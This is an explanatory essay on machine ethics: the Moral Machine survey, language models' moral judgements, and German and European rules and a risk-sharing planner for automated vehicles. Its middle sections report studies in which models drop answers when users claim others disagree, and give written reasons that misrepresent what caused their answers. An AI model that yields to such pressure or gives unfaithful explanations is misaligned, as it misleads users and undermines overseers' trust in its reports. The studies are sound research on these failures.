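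The Condorcet jury theorem shows how a crowd's reliability depends on that of its members. If 101 independent judges answer a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time when each has a 40% chance. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowds can be a good source of judgements about easy cases. But the Moral Machine's dilemmas are complex and controversial, so there is no good reason to expect ordinary people to be reliable about them, and the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority.

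It is also unclear what larger models are getting better at. Takemoto argues that they can't have memorised the answers, because the program generates new dilemmas. That rules out memorising particular dilemmas, but the models could still have learned the survey's overall results from their training data. Newspapers and academic articles have often reported that Moral Machine users preferred to save younger people over older people, larger groups over smaller ones and humans over animals, and a larger model retains more of what it was trained on. Researchers could test this by collecting people's answers about attributes that the survey never included and comparing them with the models' answers.

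### Other languages and other wordings

Because a language model works with text, its verdict can change with the language or phrasing of a dilemma. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Levine and colleagues gave 19 models dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in 112 languages. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Pull or Not to Pull?* that the study found ethical inconsistencies and that the models' agreement with people's preferences varied between languages.

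Ding and colleagues caution that translation may have caused some of the differences between languages, and that the dilemmas lost some of their moral expressiveness in languages with little training text. If a model saves the elderly man in one language and the boy in another, it may have learned different values from the two bodies of text, or the word for "elderly" may be more respectful in one translation. Languages also don't correspond neatly to the countries in the Moral Machine data. Spanish speakers live in some twenty countries, so it is unclear whose preferences a model's Spanish answers should match.

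Even within English, wording can affect models' moral judgements. Kim and Flanigan (2026) review earlier work on this in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*. Scherrer and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers varied with phrasing, especially in ambiguous cases. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that the framing of a yes-or-no question could reverse a model's moral decision, and that models showed an amplified omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. People are sensitive to wording too, but a company may put the same model into many products, so its sensitivity to a particular phrasing could affect a great many answers in the same way.

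Ding and colleagues used only English and varied the instructions. They gave 14 models, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3, 27 humorous trolley problems from an online game. Each model answered every problem once under each of ten instructions, such as following utilitarianism or family loyalty. The models pulled the lever in 82% of cases under the utilitarian instruction, 66% with no particular ethical theory, and 31% under family loyalty.

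Models unsurprisingly follow such instructions, which is useful for some purposes, but it means that a model has no single, fixed set of moral preferences for a researcher to measure. The paper's comparison with human players is less reliable. In its table, 38% of players would sacrifice themselves for five people, but in its text, public support for self-sacrifice is 82%.

### Pressure from users

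Kim and Flanigan asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a remark that experts or most people favoured one answer. Sometimes the remark pointed to the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and sometimes to the other one. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four versions of Llama, a Mistral model and two versions of Qwen3.

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
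|---|---|---|
| Correct before any remark | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful remark | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a misleading remark | 31.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models followed helpful remarks more often than misleading ones. On moral questions, they followed both equally often, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness.

The first row of the table undermines this conclusion. On the moral questions, the models did no better than guessing before they were pressured. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, its "correct" answers are just those that happened to match the label. There is then no reason for it to give up correct and incorrect answers at different rates when told that others disagree, and the two rates are in fact equal. This equality follows from the chance-level accuracy and is not a separate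 finding about how models respond to pressure.

GPT-4o got 48.6% of the moral questions right, which is suspiciously low given that GPT-4 had agreed with 79.5% of the labels in Delphi's test. The questions came from ETHICS, a set of labelled moral scenarios that also supplied a small part of Delphi's data. Perhaps they lost information when the researchers converted them to a choice between A and B.

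The models often changed their moral answers merely because somebody claimed that others disagreed. Under misleading remarks, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters abandoned 10% of its matching answers, GPT-4o 13% and GPT-4o-mini 68%. Even among answers to which the models had given a probability above 0.9, they abandoned 41% of the moral ones and 19% of the factual ones. Asking a model to reason first made it more likely to follow both kinds of remark.

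### Reasons that don't match choices

Unlike a table of weights, a language model can also explain its verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 explanations for six classic dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Other language models then assigned each explanation to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These models placed 86% of the explanations in the top two stages, which involve abstract principles, compared with about 20% for people.

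Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models to sound like moral philosophers, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They report that the models' choices mostly matched their reasons, but that some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage.

It is doubtful that a choice alone can be assigned a stage of moral development. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, because someone at any stage might say that Heinz should or shouldn't steal it. The supposed mismatch therefore depends on which stage the scoring models assigned to each choice.

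Ding and colleagues used a simpler criterion, counting a contradiction when a model argued against pulling the lever and then answered "yes", or the reverse. This happened in 8% of answers when the instructions named no ethical theory, and in 5% to 14% when they named one. The rate was highest for deontology, where models often recited a rule against harming the innocent and then chose to save the greater number.

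A model's explanation may agree with its choice but leave out what determined it. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' written reasoning can systematically misrepresent the causes of their answers. For moral dilemmas, researchers can use the AMCE to check what influenced a model's answers without relying on its explanations. If the answers change when a man in the dilemma is replaced by a woman, sex influenced them, even if the model only ever cites the duty to minimise harm.

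## From what people prefer to what vehicles should do

Researchers can use an AMCE to show that a pedestrian's sex influenced people's choices, but not to determine whether cars should take it into account. Those who want cars to reflect public preferences therefore have to argue for that separately.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that engineers would need a precise statement of the correct ethical principles to program a car ethically, but philosophers have argued about those principles for centuries. Researchers studying fairness in machine learning have suggested using an approximation that society agrees on. Since society doesn't agree either, Noothigattu and colleagues propose aggregating people's opinions.

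They also quote a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues suggesting that combining many people's moral views might produce a system morally better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. In the Moral Machine article, Awad and colleagues add the practical reason that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, their work would be useless if the public rejected the solution and refused to adopt the cars.

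### Do the reasons hold up?

The disagreement is only partial. The Moral Machine left out race and nationality, and the philosophers Lazar and Klein (2018) agree with that choice in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*. Presumably no survey result would change their minds. The survey's design thus already reflected a moral judgement about which preferences should count. Aggregating preferences requires further judgements about who votes and how much to protect minorities. People may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on whom to save, but choosing a procedure still requires ethical principles.

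The argument from acceptance is a good reason to find out what the public thinks. It supports avoiding rules that people would find intolerable, which requires much less than following their strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, but the survey recorded which outcome users chose, not how angry the other outcome would make them. Most people chose equal treatment of young and old when Bigman and Gray offered it, so many might accept a car that ignored age. Awad and colleagues also acknowledge that preferences may change once cars have killed identifiable people.

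If it's true that nobody knows the right principles, we can't check whether people's mistakes cancel out when their judgements are averaged, as hoped, or all lean the same way. If most people share a prejudice, averaging will preserve it, just as it preserves format effects.

### Informing policy or automating decisions

Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan worked on both the Moral Machine article and the voting paper, but the two make different claims. In the article, Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy and that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. They hope the survey will prompt governments to hold public consultations. In the voting paper, Noothigattu and colleagues claim that aggregating opinions can automate decisions even without agreed principles, although they reserve this for emergencies that the law does not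 settle.

The article is not entirely consistent on this point. Its accepted manuscript describes a hoped-for future in which people decide as a community what is right and machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

The conference version of the voting paper was the first publication to use the Moral Machine data, and the Moral Machine article followed in October 2018. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, reverses this order, saying that a descriptive project turned normative when some of its researchers published the voting system "a month later". The actual order undermines the story of a gradual drift from description to prescription, but it doesn't affect LaCroix's main criticism that facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves establish what a machine ought to do.

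### Why a popular choice can be wrong

Lazar and Klein make the same criticism, arguing that a human driver who had killed somebody could not justify it by pointing out that most people would have done the same. They want ethical machines to reflect people's best judgements, but an online quiz collects their first ones. They also regard disagreement as a moral problem, which people should handle through debate and mutual justification instead of by counting clicks.

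A defender of voting could reply that a car's programming is more like a law than one driver's act, and that majority support helps justify laws. Debate may also leave people divided, and then a vote is still needed. Both points seem right, but they support a vote by citizens who know what they are deciding and can hear the other side's reasons. Moral Machine users did not debate the questions, and they were not deciding what cars would do.

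LaCroix objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of how well a system performs on it. A benchmark that scores systems by how close they come to the average Moral Machine answer uses people's opinions in place of moral facts. LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because philosophers do not design dilemmas to have correct answers. They vary a case until people's intuitions change, then look for the feature that explains the change. They conclude only that if someone has certain intuitions, a certain principle may explain them.

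He considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so social acceptability is the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure. He grants this, but says it is beside the point because researchers often present their results as if they had measured something more. This is a large concession, because it means there is nothing wrong with a benchmark labelled "agreement with survey respondents" as long as nobody calls a high score ethical.

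LaCroix also overstates his case when he says that moral dilemmas have no right answers. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and few people would hesitate to save a pedestrian over a cat. A test of such easy cases could expose a badly flawed system, though passing it would not show that a system was good.

### Crashes without certain outcomes

Moral Machine users knew who would die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. A car may fail even to identify what is in front of it. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. A ranking of victims would not have helped the car's software, which, according to LaCroix, had apparently alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object.

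Uncertainty also makes survey answers harder to apply. Lazar and Klein ask how a car should choose between a 10% chance of killing a child and a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. A car that minimises expected loss should accept the risk to the child only if her death counts as less than five times as bad as the pensioner's.

The survey's age dilemmas don't determine this ratio. Users spared the younger group in about 74.5% of them, which corresponds to a utility difference of 1.07 in the logistic model. The values could be 6.07 for the child and 5 for the pensioner, a ratio of 1.2, or 1.17 and 0.1, a ratio of nearly 12. Both pairs predict the same survey answers but imply opposite decisions in Lazar and Klein's case.

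They conclude that the survey offers no guidance here, which is slightly too strong. Dilemmas with unequal numbers give some information about how much each additional life matters, but using it requires the untested assumption that people weigh lives by probability.

### The German rules

Germany's transport minister instead asked a committee. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), led by a former constitutional judge, had fourteen members, including lawyers, philosophers, car-industry managers and an auxiliary bishop. It published twenty rules in June 2017. That August, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

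Under the rules, designers must above all prevent dilemmas, for example through defensive driving and better brakes. If harm is unavoidable, cars must be programmed to accept damage to animals or property when this prevents injury to people. The commission admits that even this rule can have bad results, since hitting a tanker might cause an oil spill, but it prefers a workable rule that helps in most cases.

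| Question | Moral Machine users tended to spare | German rules |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Humans | Humans |
| Young or old | The young | No distinction allowed |
| Women or men | Women | No distinction allowed |
| Fit or unfit | The fit | No distinction allowed |
| More or fewer people | More | No offsetting of victims, but programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, slightly | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved |

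Social status is not among the rules' examples of personal features, but the ban on distinguishing between people by such features presumably covers it.

The commission argues that cars may be programmed to reduce the number of injuries because the programming takes place before anyone knows who the victims will be. Suppose six people will be in a crash, five on one side and one on the other, and each is equally likely to be the one alone. Each person has a one-in-six chance of dying if the car saves the five, and a five-in-six chance if it saves the one. All six therefore have reason to want a car that saves the five, much as people may have reason to accept a vaccination programme that will harm a few of them.

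The argument holds only if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally. Someone who always walks alone would gain nothing from a rule that favours groups, and the rule might put her in greater danger.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It adds that the answer may be different if several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, but its members could not fully agree on this. Awad and colleagues say the rules leave open whether cars may sacrifice the few for the many, which is a fair summary of the rule on programming but omits the commission's refusal.

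The survey gives the refusal little support. Swerving into somebody who would otherwise be safe is the clearest example of what the commission wants to forbid, yet users only slightly preferred to keep the car on course.

The rules reflect a more basic worry about who decides. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving describes a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff, but in an automated car the programmer has already made the choice. Even if that choice is correct, the commission says, the driver is no longer making his own decision about his life. Letting a majority decide instead of the programmer would not remove this objection. But leaving the case unprogrammed would not return the choice to the driver either, because the car would still have to do something.

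### The European recommendations

Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, later chaired an expert group for the European Commission. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the group's report, makes twenty recommendations, which are independent advice and not law. They treat a dilemma as an extreme case of the risk management that a car does all the time, and they do not specify whom the car should save.

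The group's two main reasons are that it may be unethical and illegal to let a car actively choose to hit a particular person, and that it is hard to say when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. The group therefore considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation.

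One of these principles is a fairer distribution of danger. If cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on the road but 15% of deaths, their share of the harm is three times their share of exposure. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce this ratio, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room. These changes must not increase the total harm to other road users.

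Age can still matter here for a different reason. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that cars might take extra care around young children because their movements are harder to predict. They say that extra protection for cyclists would correct an inequality without valuing cyclists' safety more highly, and the same reasoning applies to children. That reasoning could justify braking earlier near a school, but not steering into a pensioner to save a child.

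### An algorithm that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turn this approach into software. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments and uses a neural network to predict where other road users will be. For each path and each road user, it calculates

R = pH

where p is the probability of a collision and H the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether a vehicle protects the person. It does not depend on age or sex.

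If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the planner's formula predicts that the pedestrian's speed will change by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5, solely because the car is heavier. The planner therefore gives more importance to pedestrians' risks without valuing their lives more highly.

Paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk are allowed only if no better kind of path exists. This can rule out a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre long before there is any dilemma. Among the remaining paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost, which normally also includes comfort and progress towards the destination. The cost of risk is

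J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the w's are weights. (The printed equation has J_B in the last place as well, but the text makes clear that it should be J_R.)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | The average risk to all road users |
| J_E | The average difference between two road users' risks |
| J_M | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| J_R | Risk to road users who are themselves responsible for the danger, which then counts for less |

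Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely, or steer wide and come nearer to some parked lorries.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.009 |
| Wide | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.0060 | 0.002 |

A planner that minimised only its own occupants' risk would pass closely, as would one that minimised average risk. If the average risk and the difference in risk are weighted equally and the other terms are ignored, the close path scores 0.0145 and the wide path 0.0080. The lower score is better, so the car takes the wide path, which slightly increases the overall risk but shares it more equally.

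Equal weights can also perversely lower the cost when one person's risk rises and nobody's falls. If the passenger's risk on the close path rose to 0.005 and the cyclist's stayed at 0.010, the cost would fall from 0.0145 to 0.0125. Philosophers call this levelling down. To rule it out in this formula, the weight on average risk must be more than twice the weight on equality.

As printed, the responsibility term has a similar problem. J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, but J_R does not. With five road users, a person who is half responsible and faces risk R adds R/5 − R/2 to the sum of the two terms, so increasing that person's risk lowers the combined cost. Geisslinger and colleagues say their design prevents this, and it would if J_R were also an average.

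They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights for the principles. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people to much less. The reduction was especially large for pedestrians and cyclists, although they still faced more risk than the car.

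This is encouraging, but the planner was minimising much the same quantities that the researchers measured. The simulated accidents are a better test because they do not depend on whether the planner's predictions were right. The advantage for vulnerable road users largely disappeared in those accidents, and the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in their risk model. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on their planner and tries to improve its predictions of where other road users will go.

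Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what the weights or the maximum acceptable risk should be. They want society to agree on these and plan to study users' preferences. Public opinion would then influence how cars drive every day, but researchers would have to ask new survey questions, such as how much extra total risk people would accept to protect cyclists. They cannot get that figure from Moral Machine answers, because every death in the survey was certain.
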